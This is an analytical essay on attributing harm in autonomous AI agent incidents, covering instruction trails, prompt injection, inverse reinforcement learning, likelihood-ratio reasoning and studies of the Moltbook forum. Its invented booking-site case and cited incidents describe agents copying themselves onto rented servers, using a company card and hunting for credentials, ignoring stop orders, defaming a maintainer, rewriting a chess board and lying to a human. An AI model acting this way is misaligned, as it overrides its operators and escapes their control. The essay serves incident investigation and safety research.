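# Telling a Launcher's Instructions from an AI Agent's Own Goals After an Autonomous Agent Incident

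## What can make an agent cause harm, and what counts as a goal of its own

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools, so it acts over many steps without a human approving each one. The launcher, which some sources call the operator, is the person or organisation that starts the agent and gives it its first instructions. When an agent does harm that its launcher denies having asked for, investigators have to work out whether the harm came from the launcher's instructions, from dispositions the model acquired in training, or from a goal that nobody gave it.

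The right fix depends on what caused the harm. If the instruction was bad, the launcher can write a better one. If the cause was a disposition from training, it will turn up again with the next launcher, even a careful one. It would be worse still if the agent had a goal that rewriting the prompt would not remove.

In an invented case, a small firm runs a booking website. On Friday its engineer tells an agent to "keep the service running" and goes home. On Monday she finds that the agent has rented three servers with the firm's credit card and copied itself to each one, including its software, files and passwords. Every copy calls the same language model over the internet. The site stayed up all weekend, but nobody had mentioned new servers or copies.

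### Where instructions enter an agent

The engineer's four words were a small part of what shaped the agent's behaviour. A developer had first trained the model with data and with feedback on its answers, and the effects of training can surprise the developer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI guessed that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together caused the flattery.

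The next possible cause is the system prompt, a standing text that the developer puts before every conversation. A small edit to it can have large effects. Ezell and colleagues recount that in May 2025 someone changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok to direct a specific answer on one political topic, and Grok began raising alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

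The scaffold is the software that supplies the model's prompts, memory, tools and schedule. In OpenClaw, a framework for running agents, the scaffold pastes a set of editable files into the system prompt at the start of a session, according to the *Agent runtime* documentation. AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, USER.md holds a profile of the user, and MEMORY.md, where it exists, holds long-term memory. SOUL.md is a persona file, a standing text that tells the agent what character to have and that the agent may be able to edit. By default, a message the user sends during a run steers that run. The agent can also start without a message. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide to a group of such agents, describes a "heartbeat" that wakes them about every 30 minutes, so they can run for a whole weekend with no human at the keyboard.

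An agent can also be led to cause harm by what it reads while it works, such as web pages, emails, error messages, tool output and messages from other agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when one agent delegates work to another, the second agent receives the order where a user's message would normally appear, so the task looks fully authorised. The copies on the rented servers could have taken their orders from the first agent in this way.

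These texts, from the system prompt to other agents' messages, make up the instruction trail, which doesn't include the model's training. An investigator who has the complete trail still doesn't know what the model would have done with a different one.

### Eight explanations for one weekend

Anthropic lists four causes of agent harm: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection, and a misaligned model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) divides harms into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, based partly on who, if anyone, has bad intent. Structural risks are harms that result from the interaction of many parties, with no single one at fault.

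The two lists use "misaligned" differently. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind use it for any harm that a system knowingly causes against its developer's intent, and they stretch "knowingly" to include an instinctive bias left over from training. Anthropic normally uses the word only for an agent pursuing a goal of its own, which it said it did not currently see in practice. It said this before the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because an agent can be misaligned in DeepMind's sense without having any goal of its own, a finer list is needed, and the one below is applied to the booking site.

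- Malicious instruction: the launcher wanted the harm and asked for it, perhaps in a message that nobody has found yet. The engineer might have wanted spare servers at her employer's expense. Shah and colleagues would call it misuse.
- Careless or ambiguous instruction: the launcher asked for something innocent in words that also cover the harm. "Keep the service running" sets no budget and rules out no method. Here, as with a malicious request, the agent carries out what the launcher asked, and both count as faithful execution.
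- Assigned persona: a persona file turned a manner of acting into standing policy. The agent that defamed a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib in February 2026 had a SOUL.md with the line "Don't stand down", which the maintainer reproduces in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. With a line like that in its files, the booking agent might have treated a spending limit as an obstacle.
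- Prompt injection: a third party planted text that the agent read and treated as an instruction. In the EchoLeak attack, which Ezell and colleagues analyse, hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. A server company's help page could have contained an order for three machines.
- Plain error: the agent had the facts wrong. Perhaps it took the firm's live card for a test card, or misread a monitoring page and concluded that the old server had died.
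- Overreach: in pursuit of a task it was given, the agent used means that it had reason to know nobody had authorised. Anthropic's internal incident log has an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials. The booking agent may have found the card in much the same way.
- Trained tendency: training rewarded a disposition, and the disposition shows up across many prompts. A model whose training scored it on uptime and ignored cost would rent too many servers for other launchers as well.
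- Emergent goal: the agent has an aim that no instruction supplied and that keeps guiding it when its instructions change. The telling sign would be an agent that went on copying itself after the engineer had told it to take the site down.

Trained tendencies often come from reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In a well-known example, an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners drove in circles, collecting a high score without finishing the race. An agent that has learned such a shortcut may take similar ones in real work without anyone asking it to.

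The line between a careless instruction and overreach is the hardest of these to draw, because it depends on what the launcher's words authorised. Anthropic built an automatic checker that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions and blocks whatever the user did not approve. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the checker let 17 per cent through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the checker treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The sample is small, but these mistakes suggest that human investigators could also disagree about what an instruction authorised.

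### Several causes at once, and the separate matter of blame

An investigator doesn't have to pick just one of the eight causes. In one plausible account of the weekend, three of them combined with an innocent web page. The instruction was vague, the persona file included an instruction never to give up, and training had inclined the agent to act when it could have asked. The web page, an ordinary article on reliability, recommended running several copies. If any one of these had been missing, the copies might never have appeared. Shah and colleagues say that their areas of risk overlap, and imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious human to help it steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model).

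Ezell and colleagues borrow the idea of a causal chain from aviation. The chain runs from the system's design through the circumstances of its use to the agent's final mistake, so one incident can require several fixes by different parties. After a prompt injection, for example, remedies include better input filtering and blocking websites known to carry malicious text.

Blame also depends on who could have foreseen the harm and who had a duty to prevent it. The engineer may deserve some blame for leaving a credit card where the agent could use it, even if overreach explains the purchase. An investigation could also establish beyond reasonable doubt that a trained tendency caused a harm, yet find that nobody was negligent. People who confuse blame with cause tend to treat "the launcher is responsible" as an answer to "what made the agent do it".

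### Aligned with whom?

The word "aligned" causes similar trouble when a speaker doesn't say what the agent is supposed to be aligned with. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possibilities, and how well the booking agent does depends on which one applies.

The agent did fine by the standard of instructions, because the service ran. Gabriel objects to this standard with the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Expressed intentions are a stricter test, which the agent probably fails, since the engineer presumably meant only that it should restart the site after a crash. Revealed preferences are the preferences a person's behaviour shows. If the firm had always bought the cheapest hosting, the agent could have inferred that it should keep spending low, although Gabriel points out that many different sets of preferences fit any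 given behaviour. Informed preferences are what the engineer would want if she were rational and knew the facts. The agent may pass this test, because she might have approved the rental had she known that an outage would cost more than three servers. Her interests are what is objectively good for her, which includes a working site but not stray copies holding her passwords.

The first five standards share the weakness of centring on the launcher, who may intend harm even when rational and well informed. Gabriel observes that stealing may be in someone's interest without their being entitled to steal. He prefers his sixth standard, values, under which an agent does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. He prefers it because it can combine a launcher's direction with limits that protect everyone else, though he concedes that it leaves open whose values count.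 *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds the criticism that alignment research has tended to concentrate on a single human operator, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether only the user should count. Agents that spend money and publish text involve other people from the start.

An agent can therefore be aligned with its launcher and misaligned with its developer or the public. Shah and colleagues call this misuse when the user instructs the system to do harm and it complies, against the developer's wishes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that reliably serves its user's goals also serves bad ones. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle.

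The opposite split also occurs. *Is crabby-rathbun a misaligned agent?*, a blog post named after the matplotlib agent's account, applies Gabriel's scheme and concludes that the agent followed its instructions but violated its operator's intentions and the maintainer's interests. The conclusion about intentions relies on what the operator said they were.

### Two senses of "goal"

Whether an agent had "a goal of its own" depends on what a goal is, and there are two main answers. The first is that a goal is a pattern in behaviour. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes a method of prediction called the intentional stance. The predictor treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, someone might predict that a chess computer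 won't take a knight, because it "knows" that doing so would lose a rook. Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. He contrasts this with the view that having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that a good enough examination of the brain would settle.

By this test, the booking agent had a goal if "it is trying to keep the site up" was a good predictor of what it did next. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a way to quantify this, built on Dennett's work, by measuring how well a supposed utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) predicts an agent's behaviour. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if talk of goals is useful for explaining a system, that is at least good evidence that the system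 really is an intentional agent.

This standard is low enough, though, that Dennett applies it to thermostats. If a thermostat has a goal, the booking agent surely had one, but that doesn't tell the engineer where the goal came from. The method is also harder to use on language models than on animals. Observers can mostly take a dog's drives for granted (food, safety, fighting, mating) and infer its beliefs from its actions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that the drives of language models, if they have any, are in dispute. An observer therefore has to guess a model's beliefs and desires together.

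The second answer, which goes back to philosophers such as Jerry Fodor, is that a goal is a state inside the system that drives its behaviour. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for such a state in a 32-billion-parameter coding model. They gave it short programming tasks of two to four steps, such as checking whether a list contains palindromes. To count as a goal, a state had to exist before the action began, allow the action to be carried out in different ways, and last while the action was under way.

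They found 122 attention heads, components that draw information from earlier text, whose output encoded the model's next step. From that output they could produce a plain-English description of what the model was about to do. The description was right about 60 per cent of the time at the end of the preceding line of code, and over 90 per cent of the time three tokens (small chunks of text) before the step began. When they transplanted the same output into a program in another language, the model carried out the same step there, in different code, up to 96 per cent of the time. These figures are somewhat high because another language model did the grading and gave credit for partial matches. Still, the transplant shows that a state inside the model causes its behaviour, which accurate prediction from outside could not show.

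Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps re-reading the task description, compares it with the progress visible in the text so far, and does what remains. When they changed what the heads read from the task description in the middle of a step, the model switched to a different step. The state therefore does not seem to work like a lasting resolve. However, the goals were small and spelled out in the prompt, and models of this size did not robustly hold on to a goal when they met obstacles, so the result provides little direct evidence about how an agent would act on its own over a weekend.

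If larger agents work the same way, however, an aim that lasts from Friday to Monday needs either a text for the model to re-read or a disposition in the weights that produces the aim again each time. The text might be the launcher's instruction or a note that the agent wrote into its own memory file on Friday night. With such a note, an aim that no human supplied could persist without any permanent change to the model.

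The definition of an emergent goal works with either sense because it depends on where an aim came from and whether it outlasts a change of instructions. Investigators can look into both without first settling what a goal ultimately is.

Self-copying may be weaker evidence for such a goal than it looks, because of instrumental convergence. This is the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, since money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost anything. Ezell and colleagues mention in passing that some ways of fine-tuning a model can accidentally reinforce such intermediate goals, including seeking power and acquiring resources. We would expect an agent bent on its own survival to put copies of itself on three rented servers, but an agent that cared only about the booking site might well have done the same.

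## Why behaviour alone does not reveal a goal

More than one goal could explain the stray copies on the rented servers. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, have studied this kind of ambiguity for 25 years. More observation removes only some of it.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. An algorithm then searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from a policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, first stated this problem formally and found that a large set of reward functions can make the same policy optimal. In the extreme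 case, the reward is always zero and every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, but the preference for a wide margin comes from the researcher, not from the agent's behaviour.

More data of the same kind may not help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions often fit equally well even with unlimited data. If the engineer watched her agent every weekend for a year, she still might not know whether it was trying to keep this site up, to keep any site up, or to keep its own software running. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise the same difficulty about a mouse in a maze, which might want this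 piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Adding a condition makes a goal narrower, and behaviour that never tests the condition can't show whether it is part of the goal.

Some situations can't reveal a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a maze with no cheese, where a mouse searching for cheese and a mouse wandering at random look alike. They also imagine a maze in which every path leads into one black hole, so a mouse trying to reach the hole can't do better than one that isn't trying. An act is evidence of a goal only if the agent had an alternative that would have served the goal worse. If the booking site would have stayed up whatever the agent did, its choices that weekend are poor evidence that uptime was one of its goals.

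Watching the agent in different environments is more useful. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two sources of ambiguity about an agent's rewards. One is harmless: the same preferences can be written as different rewards, since doubling every score or adding ten to each leaves the preferences in the same order. The other is serious and comes from observing the agent in too few environments. An observer who can choose the environments can eliminate this second ambiguity, in one setting with only a small number of them.

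Their proof assumes an agent that always acts optimally. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* lists what such experiments need to identify a goal: full observability, perfect generalisation to new environments, behaviour that maximises a utility function, and an observer who can intervene. According to the paper, these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. An investigator who arrives after an incident is in a worse position, because they have only one environment to examine and can no longer intervene in the events.

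### Wanting something and planning well

When an agent does not always act optimally, an observer must use the same set of actions to infer both what the agent wants and how well it turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent this second unknown as a planner, which takes in a reward function, outputs a policy, and contains all of the agent's skill and biases. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and output the observed policy.

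Suppose the booking site goes down and the agent can either restart it or rent a new server. Let R be a reward function that gives renting +1 and restarting −1. A good planner picks the action with the highest reward, while an anti-planner picks the action with the lowest.

| Agent | Reward for restarting | Reward for renting | Rule for choosing | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good planner with R | −1 | +1 | Highest reward | Rents |
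| Anti-planner with −R | +1 | −1 | Lowest reward | Rents |

The agent in the top row likes acquiring servers and is good at getting what it likes. The agent in the bottom row would much rather restart the old machine, but it reliably does what it likes least. They act identically here and would do so in every other situation, so observing them in new environments would not tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann define the anti-planner −p by the rule that −p(R) is the same policy as p(−R). Applying −p to −R therefore gives p(R), the policy the observer already saw, because the two minus signs cancel.

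Complexity is not a good reason to reject the anti-planner, even though hardly anyone would take it seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity as the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward together. By this measure, the anti-planner is barely more complex, since a programmer only has to add two minus signs. Some of the shortest explanations are also uninformative about the agent's goal. One pairs a reward of zero with a planner that replays the observed behaviour. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the agent did and has the planner collect it. These are short because they contain almost nothing beyond the information needed to reproduce the behaviour, which any explanation must contain.

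A preference for simplicity still helps. If the observer has already fixed the planner, this preference rules out goals with arbitrary exceptions, such as a desire for uptime on every day but the third Tuesday of the month. However, it can't choose between R and −R, and it may well favour the empty explanations over the sensible ones. Armstrong and Mindermann offer that last claim as a conjecture, based on how messy human psychology is. For instance, irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Language models may be messy in other ways, or less messy. The argument about minus signs doesn't depend on anything peculiar to humans, so it also applies to the booking agent.

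Ruling out the anti-planner takes a background assumption, for example that an agent able to configure three servers is roughly competent at getting what it aims for. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody can derive them from observed behaviour alone. People share many of them, which is why they often agree about what a stranger wants. For an AI agent, an investigator can partly defend the assumption of competence by pointing to training, because a developer who rewards finished tasks is unlikely to produce a system that reliably defeats its own aims.

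The assumptions used to infer a goal can also be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that every method of inferring rewards relies on a model of how wants lead to actions, and that this model will never be entirely accurate outside very narrow domains. They cite experiments in which a wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward, although the errors shrank as the model improved.

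The evaluation of goal-directedness gives a small example of how the goal an observer infers depends on whether they assume the agent plans perfectly. A 20-billion-parameter language model had to walk through a grid to a goal square. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the agent always fetched the key it needed. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards it. An observer who assumed perfect planning would have to conclude that the agent valued keys for their own sake. An observer who allowed for mistakes could conclude, as the researchers did, that the key had distracted the agent. It probably did so because most text about keys and mazes treats keys as worth having.

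The agent's beliefs are also unknown, and opposite goals can lead to the same action when paired with different beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice holds a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confident manner that he holds the one hand that beats hers. An observer could tell which goal she has by inspecting the procedure she used to decide, or by watching her play a hand in which she already knew Bob's cards.

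Knowing an agent's goal is not enough to predict what it will do if its beliefs are unknown. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that wants good outcomes and chooses between treatments A and B for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The AI might have learned either of two models of the disease. For ordinary patients the models agree completely, with B succeeding 60 per cent of the time and A 40 per cent. For patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure, the first model gives success rates of 80 per cent for B and 20 per cent for A, while the second gives 40 per cent for B and 80 per cent for A. The AI will prescribe B to these patients if it learned the first model and A if it learned the second, and no record of ordinary patients could show which model it learned.

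Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can sometimes rule out particular actions in advance. Roughly speaking, this is easier when the new situation was common in the old data.

### Adding the instruction

The formulas so far leave out the launcher. With her instruction included, the agent's policy is π(a | s, i), the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s after receiving instruction i. The engineer saw the agent's behaviour under one value of i, "keep the service running".

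One explanation of the copies is that the agent obeys badly, trying to do what the instruction asks but using excessive means. Another is that it has its own goal of keeping copies of itself running. The table gives invented probabilities that the agent will have copies running on rented servers by Monday.

| Instruction | If it obeys badly | If it has its own aim |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep the service running" | 0.8 | 0.8 |
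| "Take the site down and stop all spending" | 0.05 | 0.8 |

The two explanations make the same prediction under the engineer's actual instruction, so the copies don't favour either one, and a hundred more weekends under that instruction wouldn't help. Under the other instruction, their predictions differ by a factor of 16. An experiment that varies the prompt therefore needs a change for which the explanations make different predictions. Telling the agent to keep the service running "reliably" would probably not distinguish them, because it changes only the wording.

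A sceptic could still invoke Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem and argue that an agent that leaves the copies running may want to obey but be incompetent at shutting things down. One reply is to measure competence separately, using a method Rajcic and Søgaard describe. It first tests what an agent can do in a controlled setting, then looks at how much of that ability the agent uses on the task in question. If the booking agent shuts down servers without trouble when they hold no copies of itself, incompetence becomes an implausible explanation.

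The theorem also does not invalidate the test for an emergent goal, which is whether the behaviour persists after the instructions change. Persistence is a property of the policy π(a | s, i), and an investigator can in principle observe it without dividing the policy into a goal and a planner. The investigator can therefore find out that rewriting the prompt fails to remove the behaviour, even though the theorem prevents them from saying exactly what the agent wants.

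### How far an observation should move belief

Most evidence after an incident is weaker than a clean change of instruction, so an investigator needs a way to combine weak clues. Forensic scientists use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by the probability if a rival hypothesis is true. *The logical structure of expert evidence in court* (2024) explains that the odds of the first hypothesis against its rival after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by this ratio.

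The numbers in this example are invented. Before looking at the details, an investigator puts the probability that the booking agent had an emergent goal at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. She thinks that an agent with such a goal would have copied itself on 40 per cent of weekends like this one, and an agent without one on 10 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 4, so learning that the agent copied itself raises the odds to 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31 per cent.

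Next she learns that the agent renewed the server rental after the engineer told it in a message to stop spending. Suppose that the renewal's ratio is 5 and that, under either hypothesis, knowing about the copies would not have helped her predict the renewal. The odds then rise to 20 to 9, a probability of 69 per cent.

If she had instead learned of a fourth copy on a fourth server, she would have gained much less evidence. Whatever led the agent to make three copies would probably have led it to make another, whether or not it had a goal of its own. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 might be fair, which would raise the odds from 4:9 to only 4.8:9, or 35 per cent. If she had counted the fourth copy as fresh evidence with a ratio of 4, she would have reached 64 per cent. Many alarming acts can have a single cause, so the number of acts is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is.

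The result also depends heavily on her prior odds. If they were 1 to 999, the two independent observations would raise her estimate to about 2 per cent. Two careful people who start with different odds can therefore agree about every clue and still reach different conclusions about the agent.

A high probability that an agent with a survival goal would copy itself does not imply a high probability that an agent which copied itself has a survival goal. Confusing these two probabilities is a common mistake, known to lawyers as the prosecutor's fallacy. In the example, the first is 40 per cent and the second is 31 per cent. With the more sceptical prior, the second would be below half of one per cent.

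The strength of the evidence also depends on which rival hypothesis it is compared with. The investigator's 10 per cent for agents without an emergent goal is an average over several explanations. Suppose two thirds of these agents were merely following a vague instruction and would copy themselves 5 per cent of the time, while the other third had a persona file urging them never to give up and would do so 20 per cent of the time. Copying is then 8 times as likely under an emergent goal as under the vague instruction alone, but only twice as likely as under the persona file. An investigator who hasn't read the persona file can easily quote the larger number.

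A shocking act can still have a likelihood ratio near 1. Suppose an agent publishes a vicious article about a stranger, and only one in 500 agents with an emergent goal would do this. If one in 500 agents whose persona file encouraged them to fight back would also do it, the article doesn't change the odds between the two explanations, however rare or harmful it is. An act favours one explanation only if it is more probable under that explanation than under the other, and some ordinary-looking acts meet this test.

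*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) finds the same problem in research on scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by AI systems. In one widely cited experiment, models gave wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects after researchers instructed them to. A model that was only following instructions would also do this, however sinister it sounds. The paper suggests replacing the menacing story with a harmless one. If a model is told to recommend dessert A, learns that dessert B is better, and wavers between them, nobody sees a threat. A model that wavers between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down may be showing the same response to conflicting instructions.

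They accept that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games in a study of models playing chess against a strong program. But they object to the study also counting merely unexpected moves as possible hacking, since a weak player makes them too.

### The strangest runs reach the news

The calculation above assumes the investigator picked the booking agent at random. But people run enormous numbers of agents, and incidents become public because they are strange.

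Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model's agents do a certain eerie thing in 1 run out of 10,000 if the model has no emergent goals, and in 4 out of 10,000 if it has them. Seeing the eerie thing in a randomly chosen run gives a likelihood ratio of 4. Now suppose that people run the model 100,000 times and a journalist writes about one eerie run. About 10 such runs would occur without emergent goals and about 40 with them, so the chance of at least one is above 99.99 per cent either way, and the existence of the story gives a ratio of almost exactly 1. The total count would be informative, but to use it an investigator would need to know how many runs there were and how many eerie ones went unreported.

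The same thing can happen inside one log. An agent that works all weekend may take thousands of actions, and anyone who searches them for a creepy one will find it. The right comparison is with the creepiest action in a log of the same length from an agent that caused no trouble.

Summerfield and colleagues draw a parallel with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but her trainers had not worked out how often her signs would fit by chance. Enthusiasm for the research faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him. People who repeat a well-known story about GPT-4 often leave out similar context. The model reportedly tried to hire a TaskRabbit worker to solve a test meant to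 keep out bots, and lied to him about being blind, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for it.

Summerfield and colleagues are writing about research, where someone can at least count the runs. The problem is probably worse for incidents outside research. A publicised case is still useful, because evidence that played no part in making it famous keeps its full weight. If the booking agent made headlines for copying itself, what it did when the engineer told it to stop is still valuable evidence. The investigator should only avoid counting the copying twice, once in prior odds taken from other famous cases and again as evidence in this one.

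News coverage can also make emergent goals look rarer than they are. An agent with its own goal might behave well as long as that served the goal, and journalists would have no reason to write about it.

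## Reconstructing what the launcher asked for

In the booking example, everyone agrees on what the engineer typed. After a real incident, an investigator usually has to piece the instruction together from records held by several parties, some of whom have reasons to keep them private. This work comes before any argument about the agent's goals, because one missing message can make an agent that followed instructions look as if it was pursuing goals of its own.

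### Who holds the records

Ezell and colleagues sort the information investigators need into three groups. Activity logs hold every input and output of the model and each part of the scaffold: the system prompt, the user's messages, outside text such as web pages, the model's written reasoning and its actions, all with timestamps. System documentation identifies the model version and its settings and lists recent changes. Tool information covers what the agent's tools could do, what state they were in before and after, and how the agent got access to them.

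How the booking agent got access to the credit card would matter. Ezell and colleagues want the record to show whether an agent used the user's credentials, used the developer's, or created an account of its own. The purchase would look like the result of a careless instruction if the engineer had entered the card into the agent's payment tool herself, but like overreach if the agent had copied the number out of a file.

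No single party has all of this. The table gives the usual holders for an agent that someone runs on a rented server.

| Record | Usual holder | How it goes missing | How somebody could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona file, memory files, launcher's messages | Launcher | The launcher deletes them, or the agent overwrites them | The launcher edits the files before publishing them |
| Full prompt and output of each call to the model | Model provider | The provider deletes old logs, or never kept any | The provider alters or selects them |
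| Server and network records | Hosting company | The launcher cancels the server | Anyone who controls the server edits the logs stored on it |
| Posts, comments and code, with times | Platform | The platform or the account holder removes them | A human with the agent's password posts as the agent |

The provider's copy is probably the most useful. For an OpenClaw agent, it includes the persona file as it stood that day, and the launcher can't rewrite that copy afterwards. The provider may not keep it for long, though. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing. If the launcher runs an open model on their own computer, there is no provider's copy.

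Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers (the companies that offer an agent to users) keep complete logs for an initial period and extend that period when an incident needs investigation. They suggest longer periods for agents that can spend money or use people's accounts. An incident report should include redacted logs, the exact model version, and settings such as the random seed, so that somebody can try to reproduce the event. More sensitive material, such as the scaffold's code or access to the model, would go to investigators on request.

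Even a complete log can omit relevant facts. Ezell and colleagues note that screenshots of an agent's browser may not show whether the user or the agent accepted an agreement in an earlier session. Outsiders rarely see logs at all. Public incident databases draw largely on news reports, which contain no logs, and developers who have logs have little incentive to publish unflattering findings. The public mostly sees what a launcher, a victim or a developer chooses to release.

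### What the timing of activity can show

When an agent's prompts are gone, the times of its public actions often survive, and they give some evidence of whether a human was prompting it at the time. The largest attempt to use this evidence concerns Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Within days, its agents were discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. It was unclear whether the agents had come up with this themselves or their launchers had asked for it.

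In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to tell from the timing of agents' posts whether humans had prompted them. Moltbook's instruction file told agents to leave at least four hours between visits, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, and human prompting should make the intervals less even. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5, which Li treats as autonomous, and 54.8 per cent scored above 1.0, which Li treats as human-influenced.

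This measure can mislead because it describes an account's habits, while an investigator usually wants to know about one act. In one invented case, an agent posts exactly every four hours, but its launcher also orders a single vicious post an hour after a scheduled one. The gaps are now 4, 4, 1, 3 and 4 hours and the score is about 0.4, so the account still counts as autonomous, although a human ordered the post that matters. In another, the agent never hears from its launcher, but the launcher's laptop is off for a day and the gaps are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 28 hours. The score is above 1, so the account counts as human-influenced.

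Li had no accounts whose true status was known, so the test relied on a security breach that had forced Moltbook offline. When the site came back, every launcher had to enter new credentials by hand, and Li reasoned that the agents with attentive humans would return first. In the first six hours, 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted were irregular, against 36.9 per cent overall. This large difference is some evidence that irregularity is a sign of human involvement.

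The rest of the restart evidence is less consistent. Li also reports that the share of autonomous accounts jumped from 9.2 per cent before the shutdown to 47.9 per cent in the three days after it. Li's explanation is that heartbeat-driven agents needed no manual reconfiguration and came back before the humans did, which contradicts the reasoning behind the six-hour figure. The paper gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, but the start and end times in its methods section are nearly 68 hours apart. The shutdown also put a long gap into the record of every agent that posted on both sides of it, which would raise even a perfectly regular agent's score unless Li removed the gap before calculating it.

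Li's most quoted conclusion is that humans drove the viral content, since none of six viral themes began with a clearly autonomous account. Only four of the six originators had a usable timing score. If these four had been drawn at random from the accounts Li classified, there would be about a 51 per cent chance that none was autonomous (0.847 to the fourth power), so their timing is very weak evidence. Li adds that the themes faded after the restart, when launchers had to re-engage. But agents' use of "my human", a phrase suggested by Moltbook's own instruction file, fell by a factor of 3.9, while talk of consciousness fell by a factor of only 2.5. Humans may well have staged much of the viral content, but these figures don't establish it.

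*Form Without Function* (2026) found direct evidence against treating irregular timing as a sign of a human. Of the 100 most active agents still running near the end of its data, 99 had irregular intervals, yet their median gaps were under four minutes and often under one. The busiest performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than any human can type. The comparison with Li isn't exact, because Li left out comments, which agents often write in reaction to others. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists other reasons an agent's timing can be irregular, such as a retry after an error, a laptop that shuts down, or a user who runs out of credit for model calls. It concludes that regular timing can establish that an account is automated, but irregular timing is only weak evidence of a human.

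Even regular timing can only help show who or what started a run, and is little evidence of who supplied the aim. Li concedes that a human could schedule prompts at even intervals. More simply, a launcher who wants something nasty published can write the request into a file on Monday and let the heartbeat deliver it on Thursday.

### Launchers who wanted the harm

Speed is better evidence of automation than rhythm. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) relies heavily on it in describing GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic considers Chinese and state-sponsored. In September 2025 the group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, and it broke into a handful of them. At its peak, the system sustained several requests per second. Anthropic estimates from the speed, volume and pattern of requests that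 the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

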